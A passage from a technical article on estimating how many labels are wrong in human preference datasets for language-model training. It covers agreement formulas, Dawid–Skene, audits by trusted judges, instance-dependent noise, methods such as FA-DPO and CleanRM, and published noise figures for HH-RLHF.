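Other published figures don't fit the formula because it allows for only two answers, and the annotators could also choose a tie. In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Putting their 49.9% agreement into the formula would require the square root of a negative number. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators on 300 pairs, also with ties allowed.

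Agreement measured after filtering doesn't settle the rate either. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people graded each pair, and the researchers kept the three grades that agreed most, then dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. With only two options to choose from, any five labels would include three that matched, so this rule could produce perfect agreement from pure guessing. A graded scale weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a similar selection and other quality checks raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness ratings.

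### How close calls inflate the estimate

For the researchers who compared summaries, the implied error rate is 23% on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and 11% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a person's. If the noise were uniform, the two estimates would be the same. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

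We can extend the formula to include close calls. If p is the chance that the clean label favours the first response, then

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² × V,

where V is the average of (2p − 1)² over the dataset. V is 1 if every clean label is certain and 0 if every pair is a toss-up. For the earlier dataset in which p is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, V is 0.21. Two flawless judges would agree on only 61% of these pairs, and the simple formula would return a noise rate of 27%. With 15% flips it would return 34%. The neighbour method gave the same two figures because it makes the same calculation, with a similar pair's label standing in for the second one.

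Close comparisons are common partly because developers choose them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare only the two best reports for each query.

Collecting more labels per pair doesn't separate close calls from flips, because even exact values of q fit several combinations of ε and p. A third label does show how disagreement is spread over the pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from toss-ups, taking a majority wouldn't have helped. If every pair had the same chance of disagreement, agreement should have risen to 78%, close to the actual result. But flips on pairs with a clear answer would explain this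 result as well as close calls with no flips.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A single error rate also hides differences between annotators. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a model that estimates each annotator's error rates and the true answers together. It assumes that every item has one true answer and that the annotators' errors are independent given that answer. In a preference dataset, the model gives each annotator one error rate for pairs whose first response is better and another for pairs whose second is better.

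Dawid and Skene fit the model by expectation-maximisation. The algorithm can start from the votes, so that a pair with two votes out of three for "first" has a 2/3 probability that "first" is true. The maximisation step uses these probabilities to estimate how often "first" is the true answer and how often each annotator makes each kind of error, weighting each possible error by its probability. The expectation step then uses these rates to recompute the probabilities for each pair. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

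Suppose the current error rates of three annotators are 5%, 10% and 25%, and both answers are equally common. On one pair, the first annotator chooses "second" and the other two choose "first". The odds in favour of "first" are

(0.05/0.95) × (0.90/0.10) × (0.75/0.25) = 1.4,

which is a probability of 59%. The best annotator almost outweighs the other two. In the next maximisation step, this pair adds 0.59 of an error to the first annotator's count and 0.41 to each of the others'.

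The same example shows why three annotators are enough. If the responses are in random order and each annotator has one error rate for both answers, every two annotators give us an equation:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂),

where a₁₂ is how often annotators 1 and 2 agree. Two annotators provide one equation for two unknowns. If they agree on 86% of the pairs, both may have an error rate of 7.6%, or one may be perfect while the other errs 14% of the time. A third annotator adds an unknown but also two equations, and we can then solve for each rate:

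(1 − 2ε₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

With agreement rates of 86%, 72.5% and 70%, the right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.45/0.40 = 0.81. Its square root is 0.9, so ε₁ is 5%.

The count also works when annotators are interchangeable but their error rate depends on which answer is true. The three unknowns are then the two error rates and the share of items for which "first" is true. Two labels per item give only two independent frequencies, so a third label is needed to give three. *InstanT* (2023) gives a general proof based on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. The result fails if annotators share errors, for instance because they all favour long answers.

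The noise rate of the final dataset depends on which labels the developer keeps. In the example, keeping one randomly chosen label per pair gives a noise rate of 13.3%, but keeping the majority label gives 4%.

Close calls violate the assumption of one true answer. If two careful annotators can give different clean labels, Dawid–Skene counts one of the labels as an error. In the symmetric case, this multiplies every annotator's 1 − 2ε by √V, so on the dataset with p spread from 0.1 to 0.9, a flawless annotator appears to have a 27% error rate. The annotators' ranking doesn't change, so Dawid–Skene can help a developer choose whom to rehire even when it greatly overstates the noise rate.

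### Audits by trusted judges

The equation for two annotators has a single unknown if we already know one annotator's error rate. Li and colleagues prove similarly that, for images with several tags, two noisy tags are enough if we know how one noisy tag relates to the other's clean value. A developer can get this kind of knowledge from an audit, by drawing pairs at random and asking trusted judges to label them without seeing the recorded labels.

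If the judges find errors in 100 of 400 pairs, the estimated noise rate is 25%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/400) = 0.042,

or about four points either way. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, between 2,100 and 2,900 labels would be wrong. The margin depends on the size of the audit and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Halving it takes four times as many pairs.

This margin doesn't include the judges' own errors. If they err independently on a share r of the pairs and disagree with the recorded labels on a share D, then

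ε = (D − r)/(1 − 2r).

If D is 25%, the noise rate is 22% when the judges err on 5% of pairs and 19% when they err on 10%. Occasional errors by the judges can therefore make an audit's estimate as inaccurate as auditing too few pairs would.

Close calls can distort the estimate more. Two flawless judges disagree on 39% of the pairs in the dataset with p spread from 0.1 to 0.9, so an audit that counted every disagreement as an error would report a 39% error rate when there were no errors. The judges could mark some pairs as defensible either way, and the developer could count only clear mistakes, but the audit would then miss flipped labels on the close calls.

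Another solution is to have two trusted judges label each audited pair. Let a_J be how often the judges agree with each other and a_L how often a judge agrees with the recorded label. If the judges make no errors, 2a_J − 1 equals V and 2a_L − 1 equals (1 − 2ε)V. Dividing removes V:

ε = ½ × [1 − (2a_L − 1)/(2a_J − 1)].

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports both agreement rates for one set of comparisons. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% ± 4% of the time. The formula gives a noise rate of −9%, which means the labellers matched the researchers at least as well as the researchers matched one another. Even with the least favourable values within those margins, 75% for labellers with researchers and 77% among researchers, the noise rate is only 4%. By the researchers' own standard, these labels show little sign of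 corruption, although the simple agreement formula gave 17% for labellers on the training data. If the researchers made mistakes too, the calculation shows only how the labellers compare with them.

The method needs a large audit when most pairs are close. With p spread from 0.1 to 0.9 and 15% flips, an audit of 400 pairs has a margin of about 22 points. Reducing that margin to four points would take more than 10,000 pairs.

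The estimated rate also depends on whose judgment the developer trusts. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs in MultiPref on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. In MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar cases. On such pairs, an audit by one group would count the other group's choices as errors.

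### Correcting a detector

An audit can also turn a detector's flagged share into an estimate of the noise rate. The detector's sensitivity is the share of flipped labels that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean labels that it leaves alone. The flagged share is therefore

flagged share = ε × sensitivity + (1 − ε) × (1 − specificity),

and solving for ε gives

ε = (flagged share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

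If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 39% of a dataset, the noise rate is (0.39 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.09/0.5 = 18%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 10,000 pairs, the detector would flag 1,440 of the 1,800 flipped labels and 2,460 clean ones. A developer who discarded everything flagged would lose more clean labels than flipped ones and still keep 360 flipped labels.

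The estimate is very sensitive to specificity, because most labels are clean. If the true specificity were 0.65 instead of 0.7, the noise rate would be 9%, and at 0.75 it would be 25%. Weak detectors magnify errors further. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the randomly flipped pairs and 12% of the others, so a one-point error in the share of all pairs it flagged would change the corrected noise rate by more than five points.

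If the developer has just audited a random sample of the same dataset, the audit already estimates ε, and the detector makes that estimate only slightly more precise. The correction saves more work when the developer reuses the detector on new data without another audit, but the detector's specificity may be different on that data. A detector that often flags close calls will have a lower specificity on a dataset that contains more of them, and using the old value would overestimate the noise rate.

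### Users who never judge the same pair

Chatbot users compare answers to their own questions, so two users rarely judge the same pair, and experts can't check every question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how attentive such users are. The chatbot's developer generates the two answers with different models, one of which is usually better. An attentive user should choose the better model's answer more often than a user who clicks at random.

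In their model, user j has an attentiveness η between 0 and 1 and chooses A with probability

1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is now the chance that A's response wins among all people. This is the uniform noise equation for one user, with η = 1 − 2ε. A user with η = 0.8 gives wrong labels 10% of the time, and one with η = 0 gives them half the time. Averaged over the user's prompts, the chance of choosing A is 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), where μ is the average preference for A. If μ is 0.8 and a user chooses A in 34 of 50 comparisons, the estimate is η = (0.68 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 20% wrong labels.

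The calculation requires μ. Cai and Li give the example of a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6, who chooses A 60% of the time. A user with attentiveness 0.2 and μ = 1 also chooses A 60% of the time, because 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The two users produce the same data, even though none of the first user's labels are wrong and 40% of the second user's are. If some users were known to be fully attentive, one could estimate μ from their choices, just as one estimates ε from anchor points.

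Cai and Li assume for most of their analysis that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few tens of labelled comparisons. That may be too few to estimate the noise rate. If experts preferred A in 37 of 50 comparisons, the estimate of μ would be 0.74, with a 95% range of 0.62 to 0.86. If users chose A 64% of the time, their noise rate would be 21% at μ = 0.74, zero at 0.62 and 31% at 0.86.

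A mistake in μ matters much less if the goal is only to rank users. As long as μ is the same for everyone and above one half, users who choose A more often get a higher η, whatever the value of μ. In a simulation, Cai and Li found that replacing the true μ with a rough prior hardly changed how many attentive users they identified.

Cai and Li's algorithm is another form of expectation-maximisation. It assumes a shape for the distribution of attentiveness, such as two types of user or a smooth curve. The expectation step computes each user's likely attentiveness from their choices, and the maximisation step refits the distribution to all the users. Under the assumption about μ and some technical conditions, they prove that the estimates converge to the true distribution as the numbers of users and labels per user grow. In a simulation with two types of user, the largest relative error was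 12% for 200 users with 50 labels each and 0.5% for 800 users with 200 labels each.

To test filtering, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who labelled about 20,000 pairs. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. The researchers kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained Qwen2.5-7B on their labels with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one.

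| Source of prompts | Attentiveness of users | Trained on all labels | Trained after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types (0.2 and 0.98) | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Smooth curve, average 0.75 | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types (0.2 and 0.98) | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Smooth curve, average 0.75 | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped in all four cases, but the discard rate wasn't based on an estimate of ε. With two types of user, 20% of users were casual and the overall noise rate was about 9%. A perfect filter for casual users would have discarded 4,000 labels, 2,400 of them correct.

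Filtering also helped more when the gap between the two models was larger. On UltraFeedback with the smooth curve, it raised the win rate from 58% to 64% at μ = 0.98 and from 60% to 64% at μ = 0.74. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and the win rate stayed at 59%. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness gave 67% in all three cases.

These results come from favourable conditions. The same reward model simulated the attentive users and judged the trained models, and careless users chose at random. Real users may instead have consistent biases. If model A also writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look attentive.

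Users also ask different questions. Suppose a fully attentive specialist asks questions on which A wins only 60% of the time, while μ is 0.8 for users in general. The method would estimate the specialist's attentiveness as 0.33 and might discard all of their labels. Cai and Li acknowledge that attentiveness isn't identifiable if μ can vary freely between users. They suggest grouping users by topic, estimating μ for each user with a reward model, or placing a prior on it. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two known groups, the algorithm's estimates started at 0.51 for both groups and moved towards the true values of 0.6 and 0.9.

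## Can the rate be identified when errors depend on the example?

Most of the calculations so far gave every pair the same flip probability, but judges probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* describes harder, ambiguous and degraded examples as naturally more likely to be mislabeled. If the flip probability ρ(x) varies by pair, the noise rate ε is its average over all pairs, and each pair adds another unknown.

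### One equation, two unknowns

For a single pair, we can write the noise equation as

q = p + ρ(1 − 2p).

If q is 0.7, careful judges may split 70 to 30, with no labels flipped (p = 0.7, ρ = 0). They may split 90 to 10, with a quarter of the labels flipped (p = 0.9, ρ = 0.25). Or they may all agree, with 30% of the labels flipped (p = 1, ρ = 0.3).

To find every explanation, pick any ρ below one half and solve for p:

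p = (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

This is a valid probability exactly when ρ is no larger than q and no larger than 1 − q. Every ρ from 0 to min(q, 1 − q) therefore reproduces the observed labels. Nothing ties the choice for one pair to the choice for another, so all the flip probabilities could be zero, all could be at their maximum, or they could take any values in between. If no flip probability exceeds one half, the data tell us only that

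0 ≤ ε ≤ average of min(q, 1 − q).

More labels can't narrow this range. Under uniform noise, the ceiling was the smallest value of min(q, 1 − q) in the dataset, but when errors depend on the example, it is the average. In the earlier dataset, where p is spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and 15% of the labels are flipped, the ceiling rises from 22% to 36%. A developer who discarded 30% of that dataset would have to be losing clean labels under uniform noise, but without that assumption we can't conclude this from the labels. Anchor points also help less, because each one reveals only its own flip probability.

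*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) makes the same point by splitting the error process into two steps. Flipping 30% of the labels has the same effect as flipping 10% and then flipping 25% of the resulting labels, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 = 1 − 2 × 0.3. The first step turns p = 1 into 0.9, and the second turns 0.9 into 0.7. The labels look the same whether we count the first step as error or as honest disagreement.

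The limit of one half is a stronger assumption here than under uniform noise, where it was enough for most labels in the dataset to be right. Now at least half the labels have to be right on every pair. Without that limit, ρ = 1 with p = 1 − q also fits every pair, and ε could be anything from 0 to 100%. If all the judges share a bias, such as always choosing the longer response, the limit fails on every pair where the shorter response is better.

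### When every pair has a right answer

There is one important exception. If careful judges never split, p is 0 or 1, so q is either ρ or 1 − ρ. With ρ below one half, this gives

ρ = min(q, 1 − q).

The data then determine the flip probability of every pair, however it varies, and ε equals the ceiling. But the assumption counts all disagreement as error. It would give a noise rate of 30% for the dataset with p spread from 0.1 to 0.9 and no flips.

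The developer also needs q for each pair, and a single label doesn't reveal it. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, concede that requiring q may look odd when each example has only one label, and they point to tools that estimate it by regression. For preference data, that tool is a reward model, and its errors carry over into the noise estimate. A model that has memorised the labels underestimates the noise, as before, and one that can't tell pairs apart overestimates it. Suppose two kinds of pair are equally common, with q = 0.9 and q = 0.3. The true average of min(q, 1 − q) is 0.2, but a model that estimates q as 0.6 for both kinds gives an average of 0.4.

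One version of the ceiling uses only a model's error rate on held-out labels, so it doesn't need accurate probabilities. The average of min(q, 1 − q) is the lowest error rate any model could reach on the recorded labels of new pairs, so a real model's error rate is at least that high. If a reward model predicts 75% of held-out labels correctly, ε is at most 25%, apart from sampling error. This holds with or without close calls, as long as no flip probability exceeds one half. A ceiling can be enough for some purposes. Diochnos covers a learning result that needs only an upper bound on the noise rate, and shows how to estimate that bound from a separate set of examples.

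### Three labels from one clean label

Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per example are enough to identify each example's flip probabilities, and that two are not enough in general. The three labels must be independent given the clean label, have the same error rates, and be informative, meaning that their probabilities change with the clean label.

The proof uses Kruskal's theorem. It treats the clean label as a hidden variable with K possible values, and each observed label as a measurement of it, described by a matrix of probabilities. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent. With n measurements, the matrices are identifiable if their Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2K + n − 1. When there are two classes, an informative label has rank 2, so the ranks of three labels add up to the 6 that the theorem requires,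 while the ranks of two labels add up to 4, one less than it requires.

Failing Kruskal's condition doesn't prove that two labels per example are too few to identify the error rates, so Liu and colleagues also give a counterexample. In one version, 70% of the clean labels are positive and both error rates are 20%. In the other, 80% are positive, and the error rates are 24.2% for positives and 7% for negatives. Either way, the two labels are both positive 46% of the time and both negative 22% of the time. This ambiguity depends on unequal error rates, because if a flip is equally likely whichever response is better, the earlier agreement formula recovers ρ from two labels.

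That would make preference pairs an easy case if all the labels for a pair came from the same clean label, as the theorem assumes. This could be true when the right answer depends on a fact that the judges know but the dataset omits, such as the user's city when the pair is two restaurant suggestions. On a close call, however, each careful judge makes a separate choice, so they don't share a clean label. The table shows how much this matters for the three explanations of q = 0.7.

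| Explanation | All three labels agree, one shared clean label | All three labels agree, separate choices |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, ρ = 0 | 100% | 37% |
| p = 0.9, ρ = 0.25 | 44% | 37% |
| p = 1, ρ = 0.3 | 37% | 37% |

With a shared clean label, the three explanations predict different rates of agreement, but with separate choices they predict the same rate for any number of labels, because p and ρ then affect the labels only through q. Even with a shared clean label, one set of three labels doesn't show how often such sets agree, so the developer has to pool similar pairs. Li and colleagues also use Kruskal's theorem for their result on images with several tags, but their proof assumes that error rates don't depend on the image.

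### When judges find the same pairs hard

Agreement between judges can give the wrong noise rate even if every pair has a right answer. Suppose nobody errs on the easy half of a dataset, and each judge errs on the hard half with probability 40%, so the overall noise rate ε is 20%. On any given pair, the judges err independently. Over the whole dataset, their errors are correlated because they all fall on the hard pairs. Two judges are both wrong on 8% of the pairs, twice the 4% that independent errors would produce. They disagree on 24%, and the agreement formula for two labels gives a noise rate of 14% instead of 20%.

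In general, the share of pairs on which two judges disagree is

2ε(1 − ε) − 2Var(ρ),

where Var(ρ) is the variance of the flip probability across pairs. The more the difficulty varies, the less the judges disagree and the further the formula falls below ε.

A third judge doesn't correct this. With two options, three judges are either unanimous or split two to one, and the pairwise disagreement rate already determines how often each happens. A Dawid–Skene model with equal error rates would still give each judge a rate of 14%. A fourth judge adds information. In the example, four judges would split evenly on 17% of the pairs, compared with 9% if every pair had a flip probability of 14%. The extra even splits show that q varies between pairs but not why, since error-free judges who split 60 to 40 on the hard half would produce the same counts.

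Two labels per pair still give useful bounds if judges come at random from one pool and no flip probability exceeds one half. Their disagreement rate on a pair, 2q(1 − q), is never below min(q, 1 − q), so ε can't exceed the overall disagreement rate. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data disagreed on 27.4% of comparisons, which limits ε to about 27%. If every comparison had a right answer, ε would also be at least the agreement formula's 16%, but close calls reduce that lower bound to zero.

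### Borrowing information from similar pairs

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so several methods assume that flip probabilities follow a simple pattern across the dataset. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that similar examples have similar flip probabilities. Their training loss penalises differences in estimated flip probabilities between near neighbours with the same observed label. They expect that, under this assumption, unlimited data would determine the flip probabilities uniquely.

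Smoothness alone can't identify the rate. A constant flip probability is as smooth as possible, and when q ranges from 0.22 to 0.78, every constant from 0 to 0.22 fits. The method relies more on an earlier step, which picks out examples whose likeliest clean label can be inferred. It then learns how observed labels differ from that label. With preference data, this would count a careful judge's minority vote as an error, so the estimate would again be at the top of the possible range.

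In *Part-dependent Label Noise*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020) model an example's flip probabilities as a weighted average of those of its parts. If judges err on 30% of code and 10% of prose, a pair that is one quarter code and three quarters prose would have a flip probability of 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 15%. The weights are those used to reconstruct the example from its parts. Learning the rates for each part requires at least as many anchor points per class as there are parts. A preference dataset would therefore need several pairs whose correct label is certain, with different mixtures of content, but it may not contain any. Xia and colleagues tested the method on images and news texts, and added a correction term because true anchor points may be missing.

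*MIND* (2026) also uses a weighted sum, but a neural network learns the weights, which assign each example to hidden "error modes". One mode might be a preference for length, another a failure to check facts. The paper proves that each mode's matrix can be recovered within that mode's part of the network's feature space if correct labels dominate there. The method still requires something like anchor points, but in the feature space, where the network has to construct regions that serve as them.

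Liu and colleagues show that features can also replace the extra labels. If a developer can sort examples into groups whose members share the same flip probabilities, one label per example and two informative features are enough, provided the features are independent within each clean class. If the groups are unknown, their theorem requires 4G − 1 features for G groups, which is 7 for two groups and 19 for five. Preference pairs may not have even two such features, which is also a concern for the independence method of Hirose and colleagues.

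Their experiment on CIFAR-10 images shows how much the features matter. At 40% instance-dependent noise, features from a network trained on slightly noisy labels gave an average error of 0.084 per matrix entry, no better than the roughly 0.08 from assuming that every label was right. Features from a method designed to separate independent factors reduced the error to 0.025.

### Confidence scores and causal structure

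*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) adds a score to each label, the probability that the label is right. Such a score would settle the earlier ambiguity. If q is 0.7 and the recorded label is "second", the chance that the label is clean is 100% under the first explanation, 25% under the second and zero under the third. The noise rate of the dataset would be one minus the average score.

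Ordinary confidence ratings don't measure this. A judge who marks a response as "slightly better" may be reporting a small difference in quality with complete certainty. A reward model's probabilities aren't suitable either. On a pair with q = 0.7, an accurate model gives "first" labels a score of 0.7 and "second" labels a score of 0.3. The average score is 0.58, which implies 42% noise when the highest possible rate is 30%.

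Berthon and colleagues used clean labels to test the method on Clothing1M, a set of a million automatically labelled shopping images. They trained a classifier on some of the cleanly labelled images, calibrated it on others and used its probabilities as scores. Their method reached 73.4% accuracy, against 70.1% for the best alternative. It also kept its accuracy on synthetic data when they added random errors to the scores. An estimate of ε would be less robust to such errors. Adding errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 and capping the result at 1 lowers a perfect score to 0.88 on average, so a dataset with no flips would appear to have 12% of its labels flipped.

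*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) relies on how the data was generated. If the clean label helps cause the features, as a digit's identity causes its written shape, the distribution of the features contains information about the clean labels. The paper describes this as encouraging identifiability, which is weaker than guaranteeing it. Most preference datasets have the reverse causal order, because the responses exist before anyone compares them. Golden HH is closer to the paper's causal model, because its winning responses come from GPT-4.

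### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features of the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2026) applies the single-pair noise equation to language-model training. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts each pair's flip probability by logistic regression on the responses' lengths, the probabilities the model assigns them, and their rewards under the current model. For each of these, it uses the average over the two responses and the size of the difference, so the order of the responses has no effect. It then trains the language model to make the recorded labels probable after allowing for flips.

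The predicted flip probability changes how strongly a label affects training. If the current model assigns the recorded loser a reward 2 higher than the recorded winner's, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.88. FA-DPO reduces the weight to 0.05 when the predicted flip probability is 40%. At 50% the weight is zero, and above 50% the model trains on the reversed label.

FA-DPO alternates between updating the flip predictor and updating the language model. Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss leads to the same model as clean data would if the flip probabilities are correct. They also prove that the flip predictor converges to the right parameters if the language model already matches the clean preferences exactly and the features vary enough. Each theorem assumes the other's conclusion, so together they don't show that the data determine both the flip probabilities and the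 clean preferences.

The ambiguity remains within FA-DPO's model. If the flip model's regression uses only its constant term, the noise is uniform. For q between 0.22 and 0.78, a flexible reward model could then fit the labels equally well with 5% or 15% flips. Only restrictions on the two models can separate flips from preferences, such as a reward model that can't represent a pattern the flip model can. FA-DPO therefore assumes that its flip model is right.

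For their tests, Xu and colleagues simulated flips that depended on features of the pair. A randomly initialised logistic model gave each pair a flip probability, and they reversed the label whenever this exceeded 0.8. They first adjusted the model so that it would flip roughly the intended share. They let FA-DPO's flip predictor use only the length features, so that it wouldn't match the simulation exactly. The table shows the share of clean test pairs that the trained models ordered correctly.

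| Model and dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

These gains are large, but the simulation favors FA-DPO. A pair's features fully determine whether its label flips, so FA-DPO can learn to reverse the affected labels. A method that assumes one flip rate for all pairs can't represent this pattern. The clean preferences were also unusually clear. Xu and colleagues dropped UltraFeedback pairs whose two scores were within 0.5 of each other, and even ordinary DPO ordered 98.9% of the Golden HH pairs correctly when they added no flips.

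The predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the simulated ones, which is good evidence that FA-DPO found which pairs were more likely to be flipped. It is weaker evidence about the noise rate ε, because halving every prediction would halve the estimated rate without changing the correlation.

The results also depended on the training schedule. On Golden HH with 20% flips, accuracy was 97% to 99% when the flip predictor trained first and 77% to 85% when it didn't. Ordinary optimisation trouble may explain part of the gap, but the starting point would also matter if the problem had several nearly equivalent solutions.

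### CleanRM: calibrating with a few clean labels

*CleanRM*, from October 2026, gets its extra information from clean labels. It works with single responses labelled good or bad, so each response x has two error rates, μ(x) for a good response marked bad and ν(x) for a bad one marked good. A network predicts both rates, and the method uses them to convert each recorded label r, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the clean one:

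(r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).

If good and bad labels are each flipped 20% of the time, the correction replaces a recorded "good" with 1.33 and a recorded "bad" with −0.33. These values average to the right preference, although neither is a possible label. For example, if 90% of the clean labels for similar responses are good, 74% of the recorded labels are good, and the corrected values average 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.9.

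The method then compares the converted examples with the clean ones by optimal transport, which matches one collection to another so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two examples is larger when their labels differ or their responses are dissimilar. The network adjusts its estimated error rates to reduce the total mismatch. Finally, a reward model trains with a loss that uses these rates to cancel the average effect of the errors.

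*CleanRM* includes a theorem on the identifiability of μ(x) and ν(x), but much of the answer comes from its assumptions. Clean labels on similar responses give p, and noisy labels give q. That leaves one equation, q = ν + (1 − μ − ν)p, for two unknown rates. If p = 0.7 and q = 0.62, both rates could be 20%. Judges could also be rejecting 11% of good responses and accepting no bad ones, for an overall noise rate of 8% instead of 20%. The proof gets a second equation by assuming that the converted labels average 1 for truly good responses and 0 for truly bad ones. The developer can't check this assumption without knowing the clean labels of the noisy examples.

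Preference pairs need only one rate, so clean labels could help more there. If we know p and q for a group of similar pairs, then

ρ = (p − q)/(2p − 1).

This identifies ρ except when p is exactly one half, where flips leave the label probabilities unchanged. Near one half, the estimate is very sensitive to errors in p. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.57, ρ is 15%, but the estimate would be 6% if the clean sample put p at 0.58 and 21% if it put p at 0.62. *CleanRM* leaves the extension to pairs for future work.

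Its experiments used HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content. The researchers turned the scores in each dataset into good and bad labels, kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped some of the remaining labels. A reward model trained on the clean data set the probability of each flip. The table shows R² on clean test data. R² measures how well the trained reward model predicts the labels, and a value of 1 means perfect predictions.

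| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best other method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the rates vary between responses clearly helped when the simulated noise varied. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. These scores measure the reward model, so they don't show how close the estimated error rates were to the simulated ones.

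A developer who wants only ε can instead use the clean labels to audit a random sample, which works no matter how much the flip probability varies between examples. HelpSteer has about 37,000 labelled responses, and auditing 5% of them would estimate a noise rate of 20% to within about two percentage points.

The two-judge audit formula corrects for close calls but assumes uniform noise. When ρ(x) varies across pairs, the formula returns an average of ρ(x) that gives each pair a weight of (2p − 1)², so clear pairs count most. Suppose half the pairs have p = 1 and a flip probability of 5%, and the other half have p = 0.7 and a flip probability of 25%. The noise rate is 15%, but the formula returns about 8%, because most of the flips are on pairs where the judges often disagree anyway.

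## What have estimates for real preference datasets found?

Published estimates of wrong labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset range from 7% to 39%, largely because researchers counted different things. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 39%, using Cleanlab, a program for confident learning. Fujisawa and colleagues got about 25% with Hölder-DPO. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used eight reward models to score every pair and counted how many of the models agreed with the recorded label.

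| Figure for HH-RLHF | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 39.0% | Pan and colleagues | Entries, probably single responses, whose labels Cleanlab flagged |
| About 25% | Fujisawa and colleagues | How unevenly a trained model's probabilities are spread over the recorded labels |
| 18.7% | Yeh and colleagues | Pairs on which one to three of eight reward models agreed with the label |
| 7.1% | Yeh and colleagues | Pairs on which none of the eight agreed with the label |

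### Pairs split into single responses

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on HH-RLHF, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 entries. They had probably split each preference pair into two entries, labelling the winner good and the loser bad. The entries can't be pairs, because the whole dataset has only about 169,000 pairs, according to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on a training method that uses the dataset. Setting aside 5% of those for testing would leave about 160,800, which is half of 321,600. Pan and colleagues were also training a reward model that learns from one response at a time. Their Appendix C.2, which covers the use of Cleanlab, doesn't explain how they labelled HH-RLHF.

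Splitting each pair into a "good" response and a "bad" one creates apparent errors even when every preference is correct. Suppose the better response always wins, and each response faces a random rival. A response better than 70% of the others will win 70% of its comparisons and be labeled "bad" in the other 30%. A program given the exact quality of every response would disagree with a quarter of the labels, and confident learning would estimate that 17% of the labels were wrong.

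A real classifier judges quality less accurately, which raises the estimate. If its predictions were unrelated to the labels, about half the labels would contradict them, and the estimate would be near 50%. HH-RLHF is also a hard case because many of its harmlessness pairs contain two bad responses. Splitting such a pair labels the less harmful response "good", and a classifier may reasonably flag that label even though the original preference was right.

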